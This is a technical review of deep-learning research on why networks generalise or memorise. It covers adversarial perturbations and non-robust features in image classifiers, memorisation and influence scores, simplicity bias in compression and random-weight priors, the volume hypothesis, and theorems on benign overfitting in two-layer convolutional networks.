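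In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues agreed that such perturbations exist and said they had never meant to exclude them. They claimed that some perturbations flip useful features, so removing overfitting would not end the problem. They thought Nakkiran's result supported them, because perturbations that failed to fool other networks also taught a new network nothing. They pointed out that their own network had followed the faint patterns more often than the visible content, by 43.7% to 16.2%. That result is less general than the basic finding. When Nakkiran limited the change per pixel instead of in total, ordinary perturbations gave 23.7% correct labels and 40.4% shifted ones. Accuracy was still well above chance, but the visible content had more influence.

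### The dispute since then

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned how useful the faint patterns are. They built one set of images meant to contain only robust features and another meant to contain only non-robust ones, then trained networks on each set in four ways. Three of these, such as filling in hidden parts of an image, don't use labels. They scored each network by training a simple classifier on what it had learned and dividing the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy from ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four scores was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones.

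Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. This makes the features less useful, but it doesn't make them coincidences of the training sample. A pattern that helps only in predicting labels can still predict them in new photographs, which is what the 2019 experiment measured.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer a different account of what the perturbations contain. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap and interfere slightly. An attacker can nudge many overlapping features at once until their small effects on the target add up. In small artificial networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units, more superposition made attacks more effective, and training against attacks reduced superposition. In a real image network,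 they could test only whether training against attacks reduces superposition, and only with an indirect measure. On their account, a new network can learn from the altered images because the perturbations combine traces of many useful features. This is consistent with Ilyas and colleagues' view that the perturbations carry real information, though the added pattern need not be a single faint feature of deer. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) links the two accounts by arguing that training against attacks makes networks drop non-robust features because these interfere most with the others.

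*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to settle the dispute, and it reproduced both sides' results. Networks trained on ordinary perturbations reached 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with shifted ones, while those trained on Nakkiran's kind of perturbation reached 11.3% and 7.8%.

They then measured how common each kind is. For every successful attack on one network, they calculated how much it changed the average prediction of four other networks, then divided that change by the typical difference in predictions between ordinary images of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the perturbation changed something all the networks use, while a score near 0 suggests a flaw in the attacked network alone. When the attacker could change each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range, 64.3% of successful attacks scored below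 0.1. This share fell to 39.6% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Thus, as the attacks grew larger, they went from mostly exploiting flaws of one network to mostly exploiting shared features.

The two weaknesses also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours weights whose small changes barely raise the loss, cut the share of low-scoring attacks at 3/255 from 39.6% to 16.2%. It left the average length of the change needed to manipulate shared features at 0.38, whereas training against attacks raised it to 1.61. The score has a limitation, because the networks differed only in their random seeds, and a coincidence in the training data that they all fitted would have counted as a shared feature. Accuracy on fresh photographs doesn't have this problem.

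Crawford and colleagues also show that it is hard to remove a kind of feature from data. Ilyas and colleagues had built training images meant to keep only the features a robust network uses. Ordinary training on these images produced a network that withstood small attacks much better than usual. Crawford and colleagues recreated such images and found that a network trained on them still used non-robust features. Anyone who tests a network on "cleaned" data should therefore check that the cleaning removed the intended features.

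Other papers suggest that the phenomenon is widespread. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports it in medical images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) finds that non-robust features can mislead ordinary networks even on unaltered photographs, and that robust networks classify some of these photographs better.

### Leaving examples out

The perturbation experiments concern patterns spread over a whole dataset. To find out whether a network has memorised a particular example, researchers can train it with and without that example. Feldman and Zhang did this for three image datasets in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), to test Feldman's theory that fitting odd examples improves accuracy on rare subgroups.

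They define the memorisation score of training example i as

mem(i) = Pr[correct on i after training with i] − Pr[correct on i after training without i].

The probabilities cover the randomness of training, such as the starting weights. A score near 0 means that the other examples already lead to the right answer. If networks always get a photograph right after training on it and get it right 20% of the time otherwise, its score is 0.8. The influence score asks the same question about a test example j:

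infl(i, j) = Pr[correct on j after training with i] − Pr[correct on j after training without i].

Leaving out each example in turn and training many networks each time would take far too much computation. With 50,000 examples, reaching a standard deviation of 0.1 would take about five million training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data. Of 4,000 networks, about 2,800 were trained on any given example and 1,200 were not, so the same networks can be used to score every example, with a standard error of at most about 0.017. They trained 4,000 networks each for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), and 2,000 for ImageNet, a much larger collection.

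About 32% of the ImageNet training examples had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random examples lowered it by about 2.6. Examples that the network could fit only by memorising them therefore contributed more to test accuracy than random examples did, although the difference is modest for almost a third of the data.

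The influence scores give stronger evidence. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image. They found 35 pairs in MNIST, 1,015 in CIFAR-100 and 1,641 in ImageNet. The CIFAR-100 pairs involved 888 test images, 774 of which depended strongly on only one training image.

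Removing the training images in these CIFAR-100 pairs, at most 1,015 of 50,000, lowered test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images in these pairs, accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. Those images account for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost, so the memorised examples helped almost entirely with the test images they were paired with.

An example that looks like noise may therefore carry a true feature of a rare subgroup, and deleting every odd example will make the network worse on such subgroups. However, some of the measured benefit comes from how people collected the data. CIFAR-100 contains many near-duplicates, and pairs with an influence above 0.4 were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the pairs had an influence below that, and most of those showed similar objects in different photographs.

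A high memorisation score doesn't show whether an example is useful. Feldman and Zhang found unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled images among the highest scores. In CIFAR-100, 18,099 training images scored above 0.25, but at most 1,015 of them, about 6%, strongly influenced a particular test image. The rest may be mislabelled or help a little with many images, or the test set may contain no other member of their subgroup. Strong influence on a test image is good evidence that an example is useful, but a lack of influence in one test set doesn't show that the example is noise.

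The test fails if only the last layer is retrained to save computation. Feldman and Zhang tried this on CIFAR-100. They trained one network on all the data, kept its internal representation and retrained the last layer on random subsets, which identified just 38 memorised examples. The earlier layers had already placed the memorised images close to others of their class, so leaving an image out when retraining the last layer made little difference.

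Later work has questioned what the memorisation score measures. *APEX* (2026) cites evidence that unusual but valid examples and noisy ones behave differently during training, even though both receive high scores. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares the score with how well a network can predict random labels assigned to individual images, which requires memorising noise. The two measures showed no correlation on CIFAR-100. The paper explains this by arguing that Feldman and Zhang's score measures generalisation, since it is high when the other examples don't lead to the right answer. The score doesn't show whether the network then fits the image through its pixel grain or through an unusual but real shape.

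### Looking inside a small network

In very small networks, researchers can see directly whether the network represents examples or features. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained networks to compress inputs with 10,000 possible features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. Each feature was absent from 99.9% of the inputs. With few training examples, the network placed the examples at the corners of a regular polygon and represented no feature clearly. With many, it placed five features at the corners of a pentagon and largely left out the rest. Error on new data was highest for training sets of intermediate size.

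Adam Jermyn, who replicated the work, found that the switch came once each feature had appeared in about ten training examples, largely regardless of how rare the features were. This pattern was less clear in networks that compressed the inputs into more than two numbers, and it is unclear how far any of these findings apply to large networks. Jermyn also repeated one example five times in a training set of 30,000. The network then represented four general features and used the place of the fifth for that single example.

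## What decides between features that fit the training data equally well?

There are 128 strings of seven 0s and 1s, and a learner has to find a rule that answers yes or no to each one. If it has seen the right answers for 64 of them, it can fill in the other 64 in 2⁶⁴ ways, or about 18 quintillion, and all of the resulting rules fit the training data perfectly. For any unseen string, half of these rules answer yes and half answer no, so a learner that chose among them at random would be right about half the time on new strings, however simple the true rule was.

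*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) uses this setting as a small model of the whole problem. It also cites the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that all learners do equally badly on unseen inputs when their performance is averaged over every possible true rule. A learner can therefore beat chance only if it favours some rules over others and the favoured ones tend to be right. A popular proposal is that neural networks favour simple rules.

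### The shortest description

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) turns this proposal into a calculation. Suppose two people have the same photographs, but only one has the labels. She can send the other person the labels at one bit each, or she can send a model that predicts labels from photographs, followed by only the information needed to correct its predictions. If the model gives probability p to the right label, a good code needs about −log₂ p bits for that label. This is the log loss used earlier, measured in bits.

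For N examples, the length of the whole message is

L(model) + Σ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where L(model) is the number of bits it takes to describe the model and the sum runs over the training labels. The theory treats a neural network as if it chose the model with the smallest total. The first term is a one-off cost and the second grows with every example, so the cheapest model depends on the size of the training set.

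The following numbers are illustrative. A lookup table lists the labels at 1 bit each. A model that uses the green background takes 50 bits to describe, plus 0.4 bits per label, which corresponds to about 92% accuracy. A model that uses the animal's shape takes 500 bits to describe, plus 0.15 bits per label, or about 98% accuracy.

| Training examples | Lookup table | Background (shortcut) | Shape (true feature) |
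|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | **50** | 70 | 508 |
| 200 | 200 | **130** | 530 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | **450** | 650 |
| 1,800 | 1,800 | **770** | **770** |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 2,050 | **1,250** |

The lookup table and the background model have the same total when N = 50 + 0.4N, at about 83 examples. The background and shape models have the same total when 50 + 0.4N = 500 + 0.15N, at 1,800 examples. The table therefore has the lowest total below about 83 examples, the shortcut (background) from there to 1,800, and the true feature (shape) beyond that. Without the shortcut, the true feature would overtake the lookup table at about 588 examples, so the shortcut delays it by about 1,200 examples.

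The lookup table represents memorisation, because it gets every training label right but gives no information about the labels of new examples. Marty and colleagues call memorisation the rational solution for a very small training set, because describing any real pattern would take more bits than the pattern would save.

In the running example, simplicity can't separate the noise feature from the weak true one. Specifying which of the 10,001 features a model follows takes log₂ 10,001, or about 13.3 bits, whether the feature is noise or not. But the compression account does guard against picking the luckiest feature. In a sample of 100, the best noise feature typically matches about 69 labels, which saves only about 10.7 bits, so listing the labels directly takes fewer bits than using the feature. The true feature is right 55% of the time and saves about 0.0072 bits per label, so it takes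 about 1,840 examples to save the 13.3 bits needed to specify it. In general, a weak feature that beats chance by ε saves about 2ε²/ln 2 bits per label, and dividing log₂ p by that gives the earlier counting rule, ln p/(2ε²).

### Coloured digits with watermarks

To test the theory on real networks, Marty and colleagues needed a value for L(model). Nobody can compute the shortest possible description of a network, so they estimated its length from how quickly the network learns. They trained a network on a few examples, used it to predict the next batch, retrained it on all the examples so far, and repeated the process. The estimated description length is the total loss on these predictions, in bits, beyond what the final model would incur. For example, a model that ends at 0.15 bits per label but averages 0.65 over its first 1,000 examples has an estimated description length of about 500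 bits. By this measure, a feature is simple if the network can learn it from few examples.

The task was to tell whether a handwritten digit was 5 or more. Each image came from one of two environments. In one, the high digits were red and the low ones green, and in the other the colours were reversed. Some versions also had a watermark, a random pattern in the last column of pixels, drawn from that environment's bank of patterns.

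The first version had no watermark, and 75% of the images came from one environment. Colour therefore agreed with the label 75% of the time, while the digit's shape always determined the label. As the theory predicted, networks trained on few images relied on colour, and those trained on many relied on shape.

In the second version, the environments were equally common, so colour alone did not predict the label. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels, so shape was right only 85% of the time. Colour was matched to the labels after flipping, so a network that learned which of 100 watermark patterns belonged to which environment could work out which label each colour indicated and get every label right. The networks relied on shape at intermediate training set sizes, then switched to the watermark as the training set grew.

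The researchers repeated such experiments with different settings. For each one, they calculated the training-set size at which the optimal model under their criterion should change, and compared it with the size at which real networks switched features. To detect the switch, they shuffled one feature at a time across the test images and checked which shuffle reduced accuracy more. Across all settings, the predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976. Networks stopped relying on colour at smaller training-set sizes when it was less reliable, and they needed more training data to start using the watermarks when there were more patterns to learn.

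This is good evidence about how features compete, but weaker evidence about why one is easier to learn. The description lengths came from training the same kind of network whose behaviour they predicted, on data in which only one feature was informative. The theory therefore takes as given that colour is easy for this network, and predicts what happens when colour and shape appear together. Each candidate model also used separate features, so the theory predicted an abrupt switch, whereas real networks switched gradually. The networks and images were small (two hidden layers of 256 units, and 32 by 32 pixels) because estimating description lengths requires training many networks from scratch.

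The reasoning behind the move to the watermark also implies that more training data can make a model less reliable. Suppose, in the illustrative example, that a fourth model combines the shape with details of the camera and the location, and that it takes 3,000 bits to describe and 0.05 bits per label. Its total description length falls below the shape model's at 25,000 examples. If those details relate differently to the labels where the model is used, the larger training set produces the less reliable model. Ahuja and colleagues had shown that a trained model can still use the background even with infinite data when the background carries extra information. Marty and colleagues add that a network may use the true feature at first and then drop it as the training set grows, so it may be robust only between a lower and an upper training-set size. They suggest that limiting the data can sometimes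 protect against complex but unreliable features.

### Networks with random weights

Mingard and colleagues reach a similar account by a different method. They give a network random weights and, without training it, record which rule it computes. The probability that it computes rule f is P(f), the network's prior.

Bayes' rule connects this to compression. After training data S, the probability of rule f is

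P(f | S) = P(S | f) P(f) / P(S).

Taking −log₂ of the top line gives the number of bits needed to encode the labels given f, plus −log₂ P(f). If P(f) is roughly 2^(−K(f)), where K(f) is the length of a description of f, then the most probable rule also gives the shortest total message. For rules that fit every training label exactly, the first term is zero, so only the prior distinguishes them.

Some of the same researchers had found earlier that P(f) falls roughly exponentially with complexity. For the seven-digit strings, they measure a rule's complexity by writing out its 128 answers and compressing them with a standard method, Lempel–Ziv. The rate of the fall matters because the number of rules with complexity K grows as 2^K. If P(f) is proportional to 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and a random network is about as likely to compute a simple rule as a complex one. If P(f) is proportional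 to 2^(−0.9K) instead, the rules of complexity 100 are together 256 times as probable as those of complexity 20.

A correlation between simplicity and good predictions doesn't prove that one causes the other, so Mingard and colleagues looked for a way to weaken the bias towards simple rules. In networks whose units apply the function tanh, they could do this by increasing the spread of the random weights. They compared spreads from 1 to 8 in a network of ten layers with 40 units each, drawing 100 million sets of random weights. At a spread of 1, the prior was nearly flat across levels of complexity. At 8, the simplest rules were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average rule, but this didn't offset the far greater number of complex rules.

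They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 strings, from 1,000 random starts for each true rule. When the true rule was simple, the strongly biased network made far fewer mistakes on the other 64. It typically found rules a little simpler than the true one, while the weakly biased network typically found more complex ones. When the true rule was very complex, both did badly. The researchers could predict how complex the rules found by training would be if they multiplied the prior from untrained networks by an estimate of how well rules of each complexity fit the data.

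The same pattern appeared with images. Networks trained to fit 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs did worse on new images when their initial weights had a larger spread or when they had more layers. When the researchers corrupted 25% or 50% of the digit labels, which makes the rule to be learned more complex, the strongly biased network lost part of its advantage.

Changing the spread of the initial weights also changes where gradient descent starts, so it may affect training in other ways. The successful predictions from untrained networks make it less likely that these other effects explain the results, but the researchers could make those predictions only for the strings, not the images.

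### What counts as simple?

"Simple" has no single definition, and a theory that calls every outcome simple explains nothing. The best-known definition is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. No procedure can compute it in general, and it depends on the programming language. Changing the language shifts every complexity by at most a fixed constant, which is negligible for very long programs but could easily exceed the 450 bits that separate the shortcut from the true feature in the illustrative example.

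A feature that is simple for one network may be complex for another. Suppose we scramble the pixels of every photograph in the same way. A fully connected network, in which every first-layer unit receives every pixel, learns just as well as before, because its random starting weights are drawn from the same distribution for every pixel. For a convolutional network, which detects small local patterns, the outline of a cow becomes much harder to learn, but the total amount of green is still easy.

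*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, a post on a mathematical theory of models with redundant parameters, supports the simplicity account but notes that networks favour low complexity under many measures, and nobody has established which one they minimise. The post suggests that for fully connected networks, it may be the size of the smallest logic circuit that computes the rule.

The post also describes a polynomial-fitting model with 15 parameters, designed to be biased towards complexity. It argues that the parameter settings with the most redundancy give a complicated curve instead of a simple one. In a reply, the mathematician Daniel Murfet doubted that this example worked but agreed that one could be built. He answered that singular learning theory measures how hard a function is to represent within a given model, which need not match the length of a program that computes it.

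Mingard and colleagues used two quite different measures, Lempel–Ziv for the strings and an estimate of how densely a network's decision boundaries are packed for the images, and report that others give similar results. This suggests that the choice of measure matters little for large contrasts, such as a regular rule against random labels. But the measures may disagree about whether a cow's outline or a patch of grass is simpler. The estimate by Marty and colleagues avoids this ambiguity by measuring complexity on the network in question, but it has to be repeated for every new kind of network.

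Even with an agreed definition of simplicity, the simplest feature may be the wrong one. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a problem engineers have failed to solve for decades is unlikely to have a trivial solution. A simple rule that seems to work on such a problem, even on held-out data, is probably a shortcut.

### Does the bias come from gradient descent or from the architecture?

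If networks with random weights already favour simple rules, gradient descent may contribute little beyond finding a rule that fits. Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested this in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023) with a procedure they call guess and check, which doesn't use gradient descent. They drew every weight at random between −1 and 1, checked whether the network classified all the training examples correctly, and if not, drew all the weights again.

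They trained on between 2 and 32 images from two classes, using a network with more than 10,000 weights. Such a network can fit the training images and still misclassify all 10,000 test images. Yet the sampled networks did about as well as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual variant, which computes each step from a small batch of examples. To explain this, they proposed the volume hypothesis: among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that predict well take up far more space than those that don't, so almost any search method will find one that predicts well.

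Chiang and colleagues compared only networks with a similar training loss, after rescaling the weights. They acknowledged in a presentation that without this step SGD would do "much much better", because most of the randomly sampled networks had higher losses.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the starting weights had also put SGD at a disadvantage. Using 16 training images, they generated 2,000 networks with each method to distinguish the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights between −1 and 1, average accuracy on new images was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess-and-check. With a standard scale for the starting weights, SGD rose to 96.3%, while guess-and-check stayed about the same.

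The reason is that large weights produce large outputs. Once such a network gets every training example right, its loss is already close to zero, so the gradient almost vanishes and training stops with the boundary between the classes close to some of the examples. Random sampling avoids this problem because rescaling a layer in these networks changes the size of the outputs but not which class has the larger one. Peleg and Hein also ran SGD from sampled networks that already fitted the data, and it improved nearly all of them. So in this experiment, SGD finds better networks than the typical network that fits the data.

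The architecture still matters. Guess and check reached over 80% accuracy from 16 images, where a learner without any bias would get 50%. *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that Chiang and colleagues' result holds with a different loss function but does not hold with an architecture built to have no preference for simple functions. Ordinary architectures can also produce networks that fit the training data but generalize poorly, though random sampling rarely finds them.

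Both guess-and-check studies used at most 32 examples. A rule that answered at random would fit 32 two-class labels about once in 4.3 billion tries, and each further example would double the number of tries needed. Later studies therefore estimate how common different kinds of network are without relying on random guesses. *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this for four tasks and networks with up to a million weights, using methods from the physics of molecules. At low training loss, the most common networks often generalized at least as well as those found by SGD, though the advantage was smaller in wide networks.

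Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the two sides disagreed because one had used tiny training sets and the other large ones. They studied training sets of sizes in between, using networks of about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which moves through the possible networks by flipping a few weights at a time. It keeps a running estimate of how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy, and becomes less likely to move to combinations it has found to be common. Once it visits all the combinations about equally often, the estimates show how common each one is.

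The table gives the test accuracy of their basic network on ten image classes. "Random" is the most common test accuracy among networks that fit all the training images. Gradient descent here uses the whole training set at each step.

| Images | Training examples | Random | Gradient descent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| Handwritten digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
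| Handwritten digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. They compared three networks on both kinds of image, with and without small batches. The gap shrank in all twelve comparisons when the number of examples rose from 30 to 300. From 300 to 600, it shrank in eight and grew slightly in most of the other four.

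Part of this shrinkage may occur only because every method gets closer to 100%. On the digits, random sampling made 1.7 times as many mistakes as gradient descent with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600, but on the clothing images the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The trend therefore depends partly on whether we compare accuracies or error ratios, though gradient descent was still more accurate in every comparison at 600 examples. Going much further would take a lot of computing time, since the longest run took 645 hours. Networks with two-valued weights may also behave differently from ordinary ones.

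Gradient descent can also do worse than random sampling would. In grokking, a network fits its training data long before it predicts new data well. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares this to a liquid that cools too fast to form a crystal. Gradient descent gets stuck in solutions that fit the training data without generalising, even though the more common solutions generalise.

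Results on network size also conflict. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, widening the layers helped SGD but made no clear difference to sampled networks, while adding layers hurt the sampled networks and either hurt SGD or left it unchanged. Pakman and colleagues found that wider networks did better under random sampling in most cases, but their results for depth were mixed. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that in matrix factorisation, a simplified model that replaces the network with a product of matrices, guess and check gets worse with width and better with depth.

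All these experiments tested networks on new examples from the same source as the training data. Networks that use a shortcut therefore also count as predicting well, and their volume could be large too. Pakman and colleagues object to the volume hypothesis for a related reason, arguing that whether a solution generalises depends on the data used to judge it. They regard simplicity as the more basic explanation and volume as a consequence of it.

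*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, October 2026) makes that link precise with a theorem about a large network whose weights are drawn uniformly from all the settings that fit the training data. If a much smaller network, with width w and depth d, could compute the true rule, then the large network, with width W and depth D, can contain it in a huge number of ways, since many of the remaining weights can vary without changing the output much. These copies take up so much of the space of settings that fit the data that a random draw will probably behave like one of them. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the share of new inputs that the large network gets wrong is at most about wdWD/n for n training examples. If the small network is 10 units wide and 3 layers deep and the large one is 1,000 wide and 10 deep, wdWD is 300,000, much smaller than the large network's total of over nine million weights.

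Madhow and Wang extend the result to training sets with some corrupted labels that the network must also fit. They add a small local spike to the simple network for each wrong label and show that the modified network still has many copies. A network could therefore memorise the wrong labels and follow the true rule almost everywhere else, without help from gradient descent. But if a fixed share ε of the labels is corrupted, the bound on the error is proportional to Wε, where W is the network's width. For a network 1,000 units wide with 1% of its labels wrong, Wε is 10 before constants, well above the maximum error rate of 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

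## When does gradient descent learn a weak signal, and when does it memorise noise?

Gradient descent changes a network's weights gradually and almost stops once the network fits the training examples. If the weights for one feature grow faster than those for another, the network may fit all the examples using the first feature before the weights for the second have changed much.

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, worked out whether a network learns a true feature or memorises noise faster when it can use either. The true feature in their model is weak only because it is small in the input. It always indicates the right label, unlike the 55% feature of the running example.

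### One patch of signal, one patch of noise

Each input has two patches, and each patch is a list of d numbers. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One patch holds the signal yμ, where μ is a fixed list, so the patch is μ for one class and −μ for the other. The other patch holds random noise ξ, which has standard deviation σ_p in every direction except that of μ, where it is zero. Writing ‖·‖ for the length of a list (the square root of its summed squares), the noise has length close to σ_p√d. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

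SNR = ‖μ‖ / (σ_p√d).

The network has m filters for class +1 and m for class −1. Each filter is a list of d weights, w. The network multiplies w entry by entry with each patch x, sums the products to get w·x, and applies the activation function σ(z) = max(0, z)^q, where q is greater than 2. The output is the average result for the +1 filters minus the average result for the −1 filters. Gradient descent changes only the filters.

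Each step adds some multiple of μ and some multiple of each training example's noise to a filter. At any moment, a filter that votes for +1 is therefore

w = w₀ + γ μ/‖μ‖² + Σ ρᵢ ξᵢ/‖ξᵢ‖²,

where w₀ is its random starting value. The number γ measures how much of the signal the filter has learned, and ρᵢ measures how far it has memorised example i. Both start at zero. With step size η and n training examples, one step of gradient descent changes them as follows:

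- γ increases by (η/nm) Σ gᵢ σ′(w·yᵢμ) ‖μ‖², summed over all the examples
- ρᵢ increases by (η/nm) gᵢ σ′(w·ξᵢ) ‖ξᵢ‖², if example i has the label +1.

Here σ′ is the slope of the activation function, and gᵢ measures how badly the network still fits example i. At the start, gᵢ is about 1/2, and it approaches zero as the network fits the example. For examples labeled −1, ρᵢ becomes slightly negative and stays small.

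### Which part grows first

Every example contains μ, so the whole training set contributes to the update to γ, whereas only example i contributes to the update to ρᵢ. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* explains more generally that solutions that apply to many examples get more frequent and more consistent updates than those that apply to only one.

Noise can make up for this by being larger. To see by how much, let a = w·μ be the filter's response to the signal and b = w·ξᵢ its response to the noise in example i. If the starting weights have standard deviation σ₀, a starts at about σ₀‖μ‖ and b at about σ₀‖ξ‖. The slope σ′(z) is q·z^(q−1) for positive z. Early in training every gᵢ is about 1/2, so apart from factors that both share, each step adds

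- a^(q−1) ‖μ‖² to the signal response
- b^(q−1) ‖ξ‖²/n to the noise response.

Dividing each increase by the current response gives the rate of proportional growth. At the start this is σ₀^(q−2)‖μ‖^q for the signal and σ₀^(q−2)‖ξ‖^q/n for the noise. The first divided by the second is

n · (‖μ‖/‖ξ‖)^q = n·SNR^q.

If this number is well above 1, the signal response grows first, and if it is well below 1, the noise responses do. The calculation ignores logarithmic factors and constants, including the one that arises because a filter that responds to μ does not respond to the half of the examples that contain −μ. The size of the starting weights cancels out, so within the range the theory allows, smaller starting weights slow both kinds of growth without changing which comes first.

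Because growth depends on a power of the current response, a small lead turns into a very large one. With q = 3, the signal response after t steps is a₀/(1 − t/T), where a₀ is its starting value and T is a constant that depends on the growth rate. The response has only doubled at t = T/2, but it reaches ten times its starting value at t = 0.9T and grows even faster after that. The noise response follows the same curve with its own T. The table applies this formula to 1,000 training examples.

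| SNR | n·SNR³ | Grows first | Growth of the other response by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 8 | Signal | 14% |
| 0.15 | 3.4 | Signal | 42% |
| 0.10 | 1 | Balanced | – |
| 0.07 | 0.34 | Noise | 52% |
| 0.05 | 0.125 | Noise | 14% |

The network can learn a signal a fifth as long as the noise while memorising almost nothing. When the signal is only a twentieth as long as the noise, the network memorises all 1,000 examples and learns almost nothing about the signal. Learning and memorising balance at an SNR of n^(−1/q), where n is the number of examples. With q = 3, increasing n from 1,000 to 8,000 would halve this SNR from 0.1 to 0.05.

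Once the signal response is large, the model fits every example, because they all contain the signal. All the gᵢ then shrink together, and the noise parts stop growing. If the noise parts grow large first, the model fits each example through that example's own noise, all at about the same time, which removes the error that would have increased γ.

### Zero training loss in both cases

Cao and colleagues turn this comparison into two theorems. Each holds with probability at least 1 − 1/d and describes the network at some step within a stated training time. The target training loss, ε, can be any positive number.

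| | n·SNR^q well above 1 | n·SNR^q well below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Signal part γ | Reaches order 1 | Stays near the starting response, σ₀‖μ‖ |
| Noise parts ρᵢ | Stay near the starting response, σ₀σ_p√d | Reach order 1 for every example |
| Training loss | At most ε | At most ε |
| Loss on new data | At most 6ε + exp(−n²) | Stays above a fixed constant |

"Well above" and "well below" mean by a logarithmic factor, and the theorems don't cover the narrow band between them. The training loss can get arbitrarily low on both sides, so one can't use it to tell whether the network has learned the signal or memorised noise. The proof follows the two stages described above. In the first, the gᵢ stay roughly constant and one part grows larger than the other. In the second, the loss goes to zero and the difference in size remains.

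Cao and colleagues call the left column benign overfitting and the right column harmful overfitting. The left column is an unusually easy case because every label is correct and the signal alone fits the whole training set. The network could have memorised noise, but fitting the data didn't require it. A training set with some wrong labels is a harder test, because the network can fit those labels only by memorising.

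### Wrong labels and ordinary networks

Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied that case. They flipped each label with a small probability p and used the ordinary ReLU activation, max(0, z), instead of a higher power. If n‖μ‖⁴ is large enough compared with σ_p⁴d, the trained network's error on new data is at most

p + exp(−n‖μ‖⁴ / (Cσ_p⁴d)),

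where C is a constant. No classifier can have an error below p, because the test labels are flipped at the same rate. If n‖μ‖⁴ is too small compared with σ_p⁴d, the error is at least p + 0.1. The training loss again goes to zero in both cases.

The outcome now depends on n·d·SNR⁴, where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, instead of n·SNR^q. This is because a ReLU has slope 1 whenever it is active, so growth no longer depends on how large a response already is, and neither the signal part nor the noise part can increasingly dominate the other. Kou and colleagues prove that the ratio of γ to the sum of the positive noise parts stays at roughly SNR² throughout training. The same filters therefore learn the signal and memorise the examples.

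A rough calculation shows how such a network can predict well. By the time the examples fit, each ρᵢ is of order 1, so γ is about n·SNR². A new input's noise is nearly perpendicular to each training example's noise, with an overlap of about 1/√d, and n such overlaps with random signs add up to about √(n/d). Suppose there are 1,000 examples, a million dimensions and an SNR of 0.01. Ignoring constants, the contributions to the output are:

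| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Signal, on any input | 0.1 |
| A training example's own noise | 1 |
| The noise in a new input | 0.03 |

On a training example with a flipped label, the memorised noise outweighs the signal, so the network outputs the wrong label it was trained on. On a new input, the signal is about three times as large as the noise and usually decides the answer. If the SNR fell to 0.003, the signal would contribute only 0.009, and the noise in new inputs would outweigh it. The signal exceeds the noise in a new input when n·SNR² > √(n/d), which is equivalent to n·d·SNR⁴ > 1.

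With q = 3, an SNR of 0.01 would be far too low for gradient descent to learn the signal, because n·SNR³ is only 0.001. The all-or-nothing outcome therefore comes from the steeper activation function and is not a general law of gradient descent, though it isn't unique to that function. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes work by Saxe and Sodhani in which, when a network has several ways to solve a problem, the one it can learn fastest tends to dominate.

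Flipped labels also directly hinder learning the signal, because each one pushes γ in the wrong direction. Kou and colleagues prove that, in their model, the correct labels keep outweighing the flipped ones as long as p is small, because the gᵢ of any two examples stay within a constant factor of each other. Without this bound, the network might fit the correctly labeled examples early, leaving only the flipped ones with a large gᵢ, and these could undo what it had learned.

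The experiments used only 20 training examples, with 10% of the labels flipped. With a signal of length 5, noise of standard deviation 1 and 100 dimensions, the test error reached 10%, the lowest possible value, while the training loss went to zero. The theorem requires the number of dimensions to be well above the square of the number of training examples, which is 400 here, so the result held somewhat outside the range of the proof.

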